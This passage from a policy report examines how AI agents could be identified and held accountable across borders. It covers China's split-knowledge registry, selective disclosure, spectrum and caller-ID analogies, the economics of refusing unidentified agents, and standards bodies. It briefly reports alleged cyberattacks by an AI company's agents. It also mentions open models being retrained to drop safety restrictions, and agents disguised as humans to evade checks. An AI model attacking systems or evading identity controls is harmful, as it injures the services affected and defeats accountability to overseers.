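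| Singapore | Model framework for agentic AI; guidance on securing agents | Advice on governance and identity spoofing, without a general duty to register |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act; guidelines for businesses | No binding obligations |

The EU rule would not help the hotel much, because it applies to AI systems that interact with people, and the order for 40 rooms went to the hotel's software. The rule also does not require the system to name its operator.

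China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued guidelines to both regulate and promote AI agents (Yang, 2026, *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*).

Otsuka and colleagues also find that no jurisdiction has a liability framework written for autonomous agents. Ordinary law still applies. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks by its agents and models, including the Hugging Face intrusion. In both cases the claimant already knew which company to pursue, whereas the hotel must first find out whom to pursue.

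Countries do not mutually recognise agent identities, according to He and colleagues. When China's agent standards came out, a Chinese official also said that there was no international consensus on managing agent identities, SESEC reports. The LEI already identifies organisations across borders, but it does not show whether a particular agent belongs to one. China plans Russian and Arabic versions of its standards and wants to promote them in Southeast Asia, according to state television's CCTV News app.

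### Surveillance and abuse

The privacy risk that Flanagan describes extends well beyond travel. A person might use agents to navigate websites despite a disability, look for new work without telling current clients, find affordable housing, or work out whether they can afford to retire. A data broker could combine all of this information if the person's agents used the same identifier everywhere.

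A government could do more harm with the same information. It could find out whose agent contacted a journalist, booked a lawyer or bought train tickets to a protest, and then revoke that person's identifier. Promises about how officials will use a register offer limited protection, because a later government can inherit the data and change the rules.

An identity requirement can backfire by making the collected names a target for criminals, as South Korea's did. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the real names of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck the law down.

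These objections are much stronger for individuals than for companies, whose names are usually public already. A scheme could require businesses to identify themselves and let private users stay anonymous unless a court orders otherwise. But a fraudster could then pose as a private user, so services might still ask anonymous customers for a deposit.

### Pseudonyms and selective disclosure

Giving an agent a different pseudonym at each service makes its records harder to link. A traveller's agent might be 4821 to an airline and 9077 to a clinic. The airline can recognise and block 4821 when it returns, but cannot use that number to find the agent in the clinic's records. The records can still be linked if the agent gives both services the same email address or payment card.

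Selective disclosure lets a holder prove one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. Suppose a bank gives the Brazilian firm a credential with its name, address and a payment guarantee. A common method works like this:

1. The bank adds a different random number to each fact and computes a fingerprint of each combination.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints and gives the firm the facts and random numbers.
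3. The firm's agent sends the hotel the signed list, along with the guarantee and its random number.
4. The hotel recomputes that fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the bank's signature. The other fingerprints do not reveal the name or address.

He and colleagues point out a weakness in formats of this type, which the EU's digital wallets use. The bank's signature is the same each time the firm shows the credential, so two services that compare signatures can tell that they have the same customer. The firm could use a different credential for each service, but the bank would still recognise its own signatures if a service shared them with it.

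Accountability also becomes optional if the user alone decides what to reveal, because the firm could refuse to give its name after a dispute begins. To prevent this, someone else has to hold the name in escrow, keeping it hidden and releasing it only under agreed conditions.

Cryptography can divide that power among several organisations. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and a computer draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives three organisations one point each as their share of the secret: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point fits many lines. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret. One organisation therefore cannot reconstruct a name by itself, even under a court order. But managing the shares for a whole country would be difficult, and a government might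 appoint all three organisations.

### China's split-knowledge design

He and colleagues describe a Chinese system that divides the information between government bodies instead. They call it split-knowledge binding. The paper predates the public launch, which the operators planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no evidence from public use. He and colleagues work for organisations involved in the system, and He also has a financial stake in the joint venture that runs it.

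Suppose a woman named Li in Beijing wants an agent to book hotels in Japan. The system works as follows:

1. Li opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), a government institution. It sends her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service, which checks her identity and face.
2. The ministry creates a reference for Li, such as R58, that it uses only with SIC. It tells SIC that R58 is a real person but does not give her name.
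3. SIC issues Li a digital identifier and stores it with R58. She does not have to repeat the face check for later agents.
4. Li installs SIC's connector and registers her agent's public key. SIC issues a credential that links the key to her digital identifier, while the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) gives the agent a readable address.
5. When the agent books a room, the connector creates a fresh proof from the credential. The hotel learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not who it is, and keeps the proof as evidence.
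6. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference for that agent. SIC returns R58.
7. The authority then orders the ministry to identify R58. The ministry returns Li's name.

| Body | What it can link | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Li and R58 | Her agent |
| SIC | R58, her digital identifier and her agent | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | R58 and her name |
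| Hotel | The agent's address and its bookings | R58 and her name |

Only the legal authority ever has both the agent's identity and the name of the person responsible for it. SIC's database contains no names and the ministry's list of references contains no agents, so a thief who copied either one could not connect an agent to a person. The hotel cannot sell or leak Li's name because it never receives the name. For companies, a different agency checks the business register, but company names are mostly public anyway.

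The separation is organisational, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot stop a state that controls both bodies from ordering them to comply. Suppose each body would wrongly obey one improper order in ten. Both would obey one in a hundred if they decided independently, but one in ten if they simply followed the same superior.

Oversight is also weak. Each body can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to review a complete search, because that would require access to both halves. The system does not tell Li when somebody has identified her. SIC can also block all her agents without knowing her name. Government agencies have to request a block formally, but the rules for appeals are unsettled.

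Other limits affect ordinary users and victims:

- The agent's address is the same everywhere, so hotels and airlines can combine their records of its activity. An agent that always books for one household may reveal whose it is.
- SIC can see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person.
- Sub-agents that use the same connector share their parent's key, so the evidence cannot show which one acted.
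- Li could lend her verified identity to a fraudster, who could then link many agents to it.
- People whom the face check wrongly rejects cannot register.
- A hotel with a claim against Li cannot discover her name privately. It has to persuade an authority to start a search.

Registration is voluntary under current Chinese law, but it could become hard to avoid if services demand the credential.

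He and colleagues argue that a hidden name is useful only if someone can eventually uncover it, because a victim needs to know whom to sue. They recommend escrow where private companies threaten users more than the state does and courts restrain, in practice, the authority that can unmask people. They advise against it where courts do not restrain that authority. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions.

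### A predicted division along rule-of-law lines

The same reasoning leads He and colleagues to a prediction about recognition between countries. Suppose country X has independent courts and country Y does not, and an agent registered in X deals with one registered in Y:

1. Escrow is defensible within X, because its courts can refuse improper requests.
2. If Y asks X to unmask a user, X must refuse unless the request meets X's own standards of due process.
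3. Each country therefore cannot count on the other to identify the person behind an agent.
4. Agreements to recognise agent identities form among countries with similar legal protections, and the market for agents divides along that line.

The prediction depends on what X will do, but the second step only describes what X ought to do. Governments sometimes cooperate with states whose courts they distrust, especially when trade or security is at stake. They can also decide case by case, as they do with extradition, instead of rejecting every identity the other country issues.

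Trade between X and Y may continue even if neither can trace agents registered in the other. For example, a hotel in X could still accept a prepaid booking from an agent registered in Y. The lack of tracing would matter more for loans, medical services and access to company systems, where a deposit may not cover the harm.

The first recognition agreements will test this prediction. If Southeast Asian countries with very different courts all accept China's agent identities, trade ties will look like the better explanation. If Japan and Singapore recognise each other's agents but both refuse those from countries with weak courts, the prediction will look stronger.

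## Securing compliance, as with radio spectrum and caller identification

The hotel can trace the order for 40 rooms only if the Singaporean operator's agent carries an identifier, and no international police force can compel the operator to give the agent one. Radio has call signs and also rules on who may use which frequency. States mostly follow those rules, although no international police force enforces them either.

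### How spectrum coordination works

Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency can drown each other out. The Radio Regulations reduce this risk as follows:

1. A company needs a licence from its government before it may transmit. The licence typically sets the frequency, the power and the location.
2. If the signal could affect stations in another country, the government first seeks that country's agreement. This is known as coordination.
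3. The government notifies the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which checks the details and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register.
4. The entry gives the station international recognition. Other states must not cause it harmful interference, which means interference that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any other radio service.
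5. National monitoring stations measure signals and work out where they come from.
6. A state that suffers interference complains to the state responsible. If that fails, it can ask the Bureau for help and then go to the Radio Regulations Board, which has 12 members elected by the ITU's member states.

Monitoring can help calm a dispute. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), which covers the Board's meeting of 29 June to 3 July, the United Kingdom had reported interference on 15,295 kHz, which the BBC uses. China monitored the frequency and found only the BBC's signal. The United Kingdom had checked it daily since 26 March and also found no interference. Monitoring is less useful when the interference is deliberate. Russia traced interference with its Yamal 402 satellite to Ukrainian territory, and the Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules, but this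 is unlikely to settle the dispute while the two countries are at war.

The Board has more power over entries in the Register. When the Bureau asked China to show that its BLMIT-1 satellite network was still operating, China did not reply, even after two reminders, and the Board ordered the Bureau to delete the entry. At the same meeting it refused to give Australia two more years to start using frequencies intended for the Optus-11 satellite. Australia blamed manufacturing problems, but the Board concluded that the operator had knowingly accepted the risks of an unproven design. In November 2026, Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU had given Open Cosmos more time to deploy its broadband network but halved the number of satellites.

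Satellite companies want the protection from interference that an entry in the ITU's frequency register provides, so they have a reason to meet the ITU's conditions. An agent registry would have similar power only if operators lost something valuable when it removed them.

### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Starlink is a satellite internet service from the American company SpaceX. Customers connect through a small terminal, which needs permission from the country it is in because it transmits radio signals. Iran prohibits the service, but people have brought terminals into the country, often to get around the government's internet restrictions. Norway is responsible for the network's main entries at the ITU, and the United States has registered other frequencies that support it.

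The complaint has been before the Board since March 2023. It relies mainly on an ITU resolution that imposes duties on both sides. Iran must do what it can to find and deactivate the terminals. Once Iran has reported them, the state that registered the network must cooperate as far as it can to stop the transmissions. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* describes how the Board responded to successive arguments against acting, and the summary of the mid-2026 meeting gives the latest decision.

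| Meeting | Argument against acting | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Norway and the US: Iran has provided no evidence of unauthorised terminals | Reliable reports are enough, and Iran does not have to provide details of the terminals |
| Mid-2025 | Norway: the operator cannot practicably check whether every terminal has entered a country that does not allow it | Starlink has disabled terminals on request in other countries |
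| November 2025 | Norway: no explicit rule requires it to force the operator to act | Norway should use every means it has to make the operator disable the terminals |
| March 2026 | US: the Board is exceeding its mandate | The Board is within its mandate, and Norway is not complying with the rules |
| June–July 2026 | None, as neither country replied | The Board repeats its requests |

The Board had good reason to reject the technical argument, because by November 2025 Starlink had located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in one area. Iran's own efforts are harder to judge. Iran told the Board that the terminals were too small and portable to find across such a large country, but did not explain what it had tried.

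Iran also asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequencies. The Board concluded in March 2026, and again in July, that it had no authority to do so. It can delete the entry of a satellite network that has stopped operating, but it cannot suspend an entry even if the responsible state ignores the resolution on unauthorised terminals. The Board will report the difficulties to the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027, where states can change the rules.

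Iran has also acted outside the Board. ASL19 (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador in Geneva wrote to the ITU's Secretary-General in January, claiming that "terrorist groups" had used the terminals to coordinate sabotage during protests. An Iranian official later said that the country had disrupted Starlink that month, according to APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026). On 4 October Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and demanded immediate action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

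Better identification would not have resolved this dispute. Iran knew which company ran the service and which state had registered it, and the company could switch off the terminals. The hotel could end up in the same position if it traced the agent to Singapore and neither the operator nor the government saw a reason to act. Stronger enforcement against the terminals would also have disconnected Iranians who relied on them to avoid censorship.

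### Why states usually comply

Most states follow the spectrum rules because they need their neighbours to do the same. Suppose a government could allow a new station that would earn $1 million a year but interfere with broadcasts across the border. Let g be what it gains, p the probability that the neighbour finds the source, and L the cost if the neighbour retaliates. Leaving aside goodwill and legal penalties, the government does better by complying if

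pL > g.

If retaliation would cost a country's own broadcasters $3 million and the neighbour has a 90% chance of locating the station, the expected cost is $2.7 million, which is more than the country would gain by breaking the rules. If the chance were only 20%, the expected cost would be $600,000, which is less than the gain.

Knowing where interference comes from is not enough to secure compliance if the affected countries don't retaliate. Italian radio stations have interfered with stations in neighbouring countries for years, and everyone involved knows where they are. The neighbours have responded with complaints and meetings. In July 2026 the Board noted new cases of interference and said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress. France reported that Italy had suspended their talks on the interference because of legal proceedings by the European Commission. Norway has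 even less to fear from Iran in the Starlink case, since the terminals in Iran cause no interference in Norway.

Agents usually resemble these exceptions. The hotel loses money when an agent orders 36 unwanted rooms, but the hotel runs no agents that could do the same to the Singaporean operator. L is therefore close to zero, even if the operator is always found. The probability of finding the operator is also lower than for a transmitter, because an agent's network address may lead only to a rented computer or a home connection.

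Large companies whose agents deal with one another every day are more likely to depend on each other. If one platform let its agents flood another with faulty requests, the other could cut it off. A single hotel can't put that pressure on a large platform, but thousands of hotels that refuse the same agents can. Phone companies and internet networks already refuse or mark some of the traffic they cannot verify.

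### Signed caller identification

A caller can make almost any number appear on the recipient's phone, which is known as spoofing. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, allows it in some circumstances, such as when a business displays its main number instead of one it uses only for outgoing calls. Scammers use the same technique to pose as banks. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing caller identification, makes this harder:

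1. The caller's phone company signs a statement containing both phone numbers, the time and a level of attestation, which indicates how much the company knows about the caller.
2. The statement travels with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It can then mark the call as verified, warn the recipient or use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* gives the share of calls that arrived with each attestation level. The company sells software for signing calls and blocking unwanted ones, and its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use the software.

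| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Share of calls received |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 30.1% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 3.3% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.3% |
| Unsigned | Nothing | 58.3% |

More than four years after the United States began requiring large phone companies to sign calls, most calls in this sample still arrived unsigned. But TNS (2025), which also sells call-verification services, found that 84% of traffic between the biggest American carriers was signed and verified in the first half of the year. One reason for the difference is that calls lose their signatures when they pass through older telephone equipment. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls through such equipment to hide that they signed them.

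A valid signature does not make a call trustworthy. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* shows that some signed calls are still robocalls. TNS reports that even A-level attestation has become less reliable, partly because of SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and make calls from elsewhere look like local mobile calls. Agents can similarly use home internet connections to disguise where their traffic comes from.

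### Calls from abroad

The biggest gap is in calls from abroad. Suppose a foreign scammer calls someone in Ohio and displays the number of an American bank. The foreign phone company does not sign the call. Rules from the FCC (2022) require the first American company to receive it, called the gateway provider, to sign it, but only on the parts of its network that use internet technology. The gateway provider cannot vouch for the caller, so it typically signs at level C. An investigator can trace the call back to the gateway provider but needs that company's records to go further.

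In October 2025 the FCC proposed telling consumers which calls come from abroad. Gateways would mark such calls, and every company that later handled one would have to pass the mark on, according to Mondaq. Foreign callers would no longer be able to display American numbers. The FCC also asked whether gateways can reliably tell which country a call comes from, so even this basic label may be hard to provide. In spring 2026 the FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposed further measures to close loopholes and make attestations more trustworthy.

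American regulators can also put pressure on foreign companies through the gateways. The FCC keeps a public database in which phone companies describe how they prevent illegal robocalls, and American companies must refuse traffic that comes directly from an unlisted provider. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against the American company Voxbeam for allegedly accepting calls from Axfone, an unlisted foreign provider, according to Roth Jackson. Some of the calls were suspected scams that displayed the numbers of major banks.

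A similar rule for agents would make a company within the country responsible for the foreign agents it lets in. For instance, Japan could fine booking platforms that accept orders from unregistered operators. The Singaporean operator would then have to register to use the platform, even though no Japanese regulator could fine it directly. But if the hotel also took bookings through its own website, unregistered agents could still reach it there.

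### Routing security

In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan. By mistake, it announced to networks around the world that it could deliver data to 256 of YouTube's addresses. Many networks accepted the announcement, and YouTube was unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps to prevent this. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement of which network may announce it, and the regional registries' certificates show that the signer really holds the block. When another network receives an announcement, its software compares the announcement with these statements. There are three possible results:

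- valid, if the right network is announcing the addresses;
- invalid, if a statement covers the addresses but the announcement does not match it;
- not found, if nobody has signed a statement for the addresses.

Networks that perform the check normally reject invalid announcements and accept valid and unsigned ones. If YouTube had signed a statement, networks that checked it would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement. Accepting unsigned routes has allowed the system to grow without disrupting internet traffic. Doug Madory and Job Snijders, two specialists in internet routing, reported in May 2024 that more than half of IPv4 routes had valid statements. A network that rejected all the others then would have lost access to nearly half of the routes.

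RPKI's basic check also has a gap. It covers only the network where a route supposedly begins, so an attacker can name the right network and falsify the rest of the path.

The hotel could adopt a similar policy by rejecting agents with false identifiers and accepting agents with none. This would protect a well-known operator from impostors but do little about anonymous agents. Someone hijacking YouTube's traffic has to announce YouTube's addresses and cannot avoid the statement that covers them, whereas someone making a false booking doesn't need to pose as any particular operator and can leave the identifier out. The hotel therefore still has to decide whether to refuse unidentified agents.

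### When refusing unidentified agents pays

Let q be the share of unidentified agents that are harmful, h the hotel's average loss from a harmful one, and v its average profit from a harmless one. Refusing unidentified agents pays if

qh > (1 − q)v.

The left side is the loss the hotel avoids per agent, and the right side is the profit it gives up. Suppose h is $100 and v is $3:

- If q is 2%, refusal avoids a loss of $2.00 (0.02 × $100) but gives up a profit of $2.94 (0.98 × $3), so the hotel should admit unidentified agents.
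- If q is 10%, refusal avoids a loss of $10.00 and gives up only $2.70, so the hotel should refuse them.

The hotel should start refusing agents when q exceeds v ÷ (v + h), here 3 ÷ 103, or about 2.9%. This threshold depends heavily on what the agent is trying to do. For access to a company's internal systems, where a harmful agent might cause a $1 million loss, the same $3 profit would justify admitting agents only if fewer than about 1 in 333,000 were harmful.

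Honest agents change q when they adopt identifiers, because they leave the unidentified group and the harmful ones stay behind. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the hotel, of which 980 are honest and 20 harmful. If a share a of the honest agents adopts identifiers and none of the harmful ones do,

q = 20 ÷ (20 + 980(1 − a)).

| Honest agents with identifiers | Harmful share of the rest | Result of admitting the rest | Better choice |
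|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | $940 profit | Admit |
| 20% | 2.5% | $352 profit | Admit |
| 50% | 3.9% | $530 loss | Refuse |
| 80% | 9.3% | $1,412 loss | Refuse |

The hotel starts refusing agents without identifiers when about 32% of honest agents have them. Refusal then gives the remaining honest operators a reason to get identifiers, which raises q further. This could make identifiers nearly compulsory without any law. It could also be unfair, because at that point the hotel would turn away about 666 honest agents to keep out 20 harmful ones.

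The calculation changes if harmful agents can get identifiers as easily as honest ones. If half of each group had one, 490 honest and 10 harmful agents would remain unidentified, and q would still be 2%. The identified group would have the same share of harmful agents, so the hotel could not use an identifier to judge the risk. An identifier could still help the hotel recover a loss if it led to someone who could pay.

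A deposit may be better than refusal. If it covered $60 of the $100 loss, h would fall to $40 and the threshold would rise to about 7%. The hotel could then keep admitting unidentified agents even after half of the honest ones had adopted identifiers.

The formula also shows why some companies will not refuse harmful traffic on their own. A phone company earns money by carrying a scam call, while the person who answers it bears the loss. The company's own h is therefore zero or even negative, so it never has a financial reason to refuse. A fine such as the one proposed for Voxbeam raises h. The same problem would arise if a cloud company rented computers to an agent that attacked someone else.

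### How many agents identify themselves

The best available count is of products. At the end of 2025, 7 of the 30 products (23%) in the index by Staufer and colleagues published labels and addresses that a website could check. If each product sent the same number of honest agents to the hotel, and the hotel accepted published labels and addresses as identification, q would rise only from 2% to 2.6%, and the hotel would still not gain by refusing unidentified agents.

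Some products generate more traffic than others, so the share of agents that identify themselves could be much higher or lower than 23%. The index also leaves out agents that companies and individuals build for themselves, which may be less likely to follow a common standard.

Studies of web traffic show that agents are becoming more common, but not how many identify themselves. Cloudflare reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was not human and that requests from AI agents had increased by more than 1,700%, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026). The non-human traffic includes search engines and other ordinary software as well as agents. Agents that successfully imitate people would be counted as human, so these measurements will tend to miss the agents that are hardest to identify.

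A more useful study for websites deciding whether to refuse an agent would measure what share of agents' requests carried an identifier the website could verify, and how often requests with and without one caused harm. A hotel could estimate both from its own bookings. It would need to include failed payments, cancellations and complaints, since it might not learn that an agent was harmful until weeks after admitting it.

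### The August 2026 workshop

On 8 and 9 August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry met to discuss the rules and systems that agents need. The Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, hosted the workshop. Hadfield and colleagues describe its proposal for agent IDs, which would work like this:

1. An agent registers with an independent registry, which links it to its principal.
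2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. It works like a licence plate, in that it means little to a stranger but lets the registry find the person behind it.
3. The agent can also register a profile. This would include its model and test results, the company that provides it, its principal, and what it may do and who authorised it.
4. A service decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile.
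5. A neutral third party holds sensitive information and releases it only through a legal process if the agent has caused harm.

Letting services choose how much to check fits the refusal model well. The hotel could ignore identity when an agent reads its price list, confirm the agent's identifier when it books a single room, and check what the agent is allowed to do before accepting an order for 40 rooms. The last check would catch the mistake only if the agent's profile included the firm's limit of 4.

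Another advantage of the proposal is that it could start without a new law or government body. Hadfield and colleagues expect companies to build it from existing and proposed standards. But adoption would be voluntary. Licence plates are useful partly because police can stop a car without one, whereas under this proposal a service may admit an agent with no identifier. Operators of harmful agents will therefore have little reason to register them until enough services refuse unregistered agents.

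Some of the design choices need more work:

- The registry links the agent to its principal, here the Brazilian firm, which cannot stop the Singaporean operator's agent. The profile should therefore name the operator as well, and the hotel should be able to reach it without first uncovering the firm.
- "Pairwise" normally means a different identifier for each service, so a hotel that blocks an agent cannot warn other hotels by sharing the identifier it saw. The registry would have to pass on the warning or suspend the agent everywhere.
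- The proposal does not settle which country's courts could order the release of a name when the hotel, the registry and the principal are in three countries.
- Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to keep track of copies and mergers. They do not specify when a copy would need a new registration.

The workshop's most practical contribution is the idea of stricter requirements for riskier actions. Hadfield and colleagues give three examples: opening a bank account, renting AI chips and making biological materials. In each case, the agent has to go through a company that a regulator can inspect, and the potential harm is large enough to justify turning away some honest customers.

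### Openly released models

The developer of an openly released model may not know that someone is running an agent on it, and so cannot attach an identifier to the agent or switch it off. Requiring developers to build identification into their products would still cover people who use those products normally, but someone with a copy of the model could write different software around it that omits the identifier.

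Training the model to comply has the same weakness. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human has explicitly asked for them. This might prevent many accidents. But a person who wanted an agent to make these transactions could retrain an open model to ignore the restriction, or explicitly ask for the transactions.

Requirements at the point of access are harder to avoid. An agent that runs an open model on a home computer still needs a payment company and a hotel to book a room. Either company can ask for an identifier without knowing which model the agent uses. The requirement has less effect on an agent that needs nothing from a legitimate company, such as one that breaks into a badly protected server or takes payment in cryptocurrency.

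### Agents that imitate people

A service can refuse unidentified agents only if it can recognise them as agents. Some agents' traffic already resembles a person's, and refusal gives even honest operators a reason to disguise their agents. The operator of a harmless shopping agent might find it easier to make the agent look like a human customer than to register it in every country where it shops.

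Attempts to detect these agents also block some people. Suppose 1,000 visitors arrive at the hotel's website without identifiers, of whom 900 are people and 100 are agents. The hotel's software recognises 90% of the agents but mistakes 5% of the people for agents. It turns away 90 agents and 45 people, so a third of those it refuses are human. If agents get better at imitating people and the software recognises only half of them, it turns away 50 agents and the same 45 people.

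The hotel could instead ask everyone to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues warn that this inconveniences ordinary users. It could also end anonymous browsing if the proof revealed users' identities. A person could still pass the check and then hand the session to an agent.

For many transactions, the hotel does not need to know whether a customer is a person or an agent if it applies the same rule to both. It could require a deposit and a confirmed contact for any order of more than 10 rooms. An agent would then gain nothing by posing as a person, and a manager who typed 40 instead of 4 would have another chance to notice the mistake.

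## Choosing the bodies that set international standards

Hotels can demand identifiers from agents only if the hotels' software can read them. If every booking platform invented its own format, the Singaporean operator would have to register with each one, and honest operators would have another reason to disguise their agents as people. Several organisations could write a common standard, and most of them have started work on agents.

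### Six venues compared

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for websites and browsers. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish standards for information technology. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, including MCP and A2A. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an American government agency. The table compares these four with the ITU and the IETF, and the speeds it lists are approximate.

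| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | Usual speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU (telecommunication standards) | 194 states and over 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies | Consensus, after consulting states on sensitive subjects | One to three years | Voluntary |
| IETF | Individuals, with no formal membership | Rough consensus, then approval by a steering group | Two years or more | Voluntary |
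| W3C | Member organisations, though anyone can join a community group | Consensus, then a review by members | Several years | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | About three years | Voluntary, but laws often refer to its standards |
| Linux Foundation agent projects | Anyone can contribute, and paying companies sit on the board | Each project's maintainers or steering committee | Months | Voluntary |
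| NIST | One agency, which consults the public | The agency decides | Months to years | Mostly voluntary, but some standards bind US federal agencies |

None of these bodies can make the Singaporean operator use an identifier. A voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid when a law requires it, or when a large customer, such as a payment network, refuses to deal with anyone who ignores it. World trade rules also push governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But those rules mainly cover goods, and an agent that books hotels provides a service.

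The ITU's entry in the table refers to its telecommunication standards, called Recommendations, which do not bind states. A different part of the organisation handles its radio rules, which are a treaty. Making the ITU responsible for agent standards would therefore not automatically produce binding rules like those on call signs.

### The ITU's focus group

On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA). A focus group does preparatory work for standards but cannot issue them. According to ITU (2026), the group is open to experts from outside the ITU's membership and plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity systems, criteria for testing them and a roadmap for later standards. It approves its reports by consensus and passes them to Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards.

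The ITU's terms of reference for FG-TIDA exclude agent protocols, AI governance, and digital ID and its content, which the ITU regards as a national matter. The first exclusion keeps the group from competing with MCP and A2A, and the last reassures governments that the ITU will not tell them how to identify their citizens. But the exclusions also remove much of what the hotel needs. FG-TIDA could describe how the hotel should decide whether to trust a Singaporean agent, but it could not write the message in which the agent presents its credential or tell Singapore how to check the operator before issuing that credential.

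The group can still do useful work under these terms. An annex suggests that it study what a proof of delegation should contain, how digital certificates might change to suit agents, and what agents need in order to make payments. For people's digital identities, the annex suggests examining how existing systems, including those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, establish trust across borders.

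Passports show how that could work for agents. Each state decides who gets its passport, but the organisation sets a common format. The chip inside carries the issuing state's digital signature, and states can share the keys for checking those signatures through a central directory. A border officer in Tokyo can therefore check a Brazilian passport without knowing Brazil's rules for issuing one, and Japan can still refuse the traveller. An agent's credential could similarly prove which state's issuer had checked the operator, and the hotel would still decide whether to accept the order.

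Study Group 17 has already begun its own projects on AI agents. At its June 2026 meeting it added 71 items to its work programme, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026), and 12 of their titles mention AI agents or agentic AI. Three concern identity: a standard data model for agents' identities, security requirements for making decentralised identities work together, and a framework for managing agents' identities with decentralised systems. Some work items never become standards.

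The same summary shows how uneven participation can be in an organisation with 194 member states. South Korea accounted for 78.3 of the meeting's 221 written contributions and China for 72.6, together 68% of the total. The United States accounted for one. These figures cover all of the study group's work, from connected cars to quantum cryptography, so they do not measure interest in agents, but they suggest that South Korean and Chinese engineers would write most of the first drafts of standards for agents.

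Debora Comparin of the French company Thales chairs FG-TIDA, with Amir Banifatemi as co-chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as a vice-chair. The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. If member states wanted the ITU to go beyond voluntary standards for agents, they could discuss that at its plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years and sets the organisation's mandate.

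### The IETF's vote on agent protocols

The IETF has no members and avoids formal votes. Its groups work by rough consensus, which means the chairs decide whether a group has properly addressed serious objections, even if some people still disagree. To start a new group, supporters usually hold a public meeting and propose a charter. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, then decides whether to approve the charter.

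Interest in agents grew quickly. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) reports that a side meeting in Montreal in late 2025 attracted 125 people in the room and about as many online. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) describes a March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, held to survey related work at other bodies, including W3C and the Linux Foundation. The July meeting in Vienna had about 1,900 participants, a number the IETF had last reached in December 2000.

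One of the proposals in Vienna, called agentproto, was for a new layer between protocols such as MCP and A2A and the internet connections beneath them. It would keep track of a task while agents joined, left or switched between text and speech. If a traveller said "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", the instruction would have to reach the right agents and leave the others alone. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of the show of hands, including these:

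| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

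The results were not binding, and only 210 of the 368 people on the IETF attendance list answered the question about forming a group. Most people supported the charter even though they had just rejected its scope. Many probably wanted a group and expected to rewrite the charter, which the chairs then invited them to do. The last row is more worrying for the proposal, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the result.

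Some participants doubted that anyone needed the new layer. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on it when their protocols already kept track of tasks. Stephen Farrell thought the IETF should wait until someone had shown that agents could safely pass on complicated information about permissions. Brian Trammell wanted a much smaller project and suggested that the new part worth standardising might be an identifier that travels with a task, along with rules for passing it on. This identifier is close to the trace identifier that an investigator would need to connect the four records of the hotel's order.

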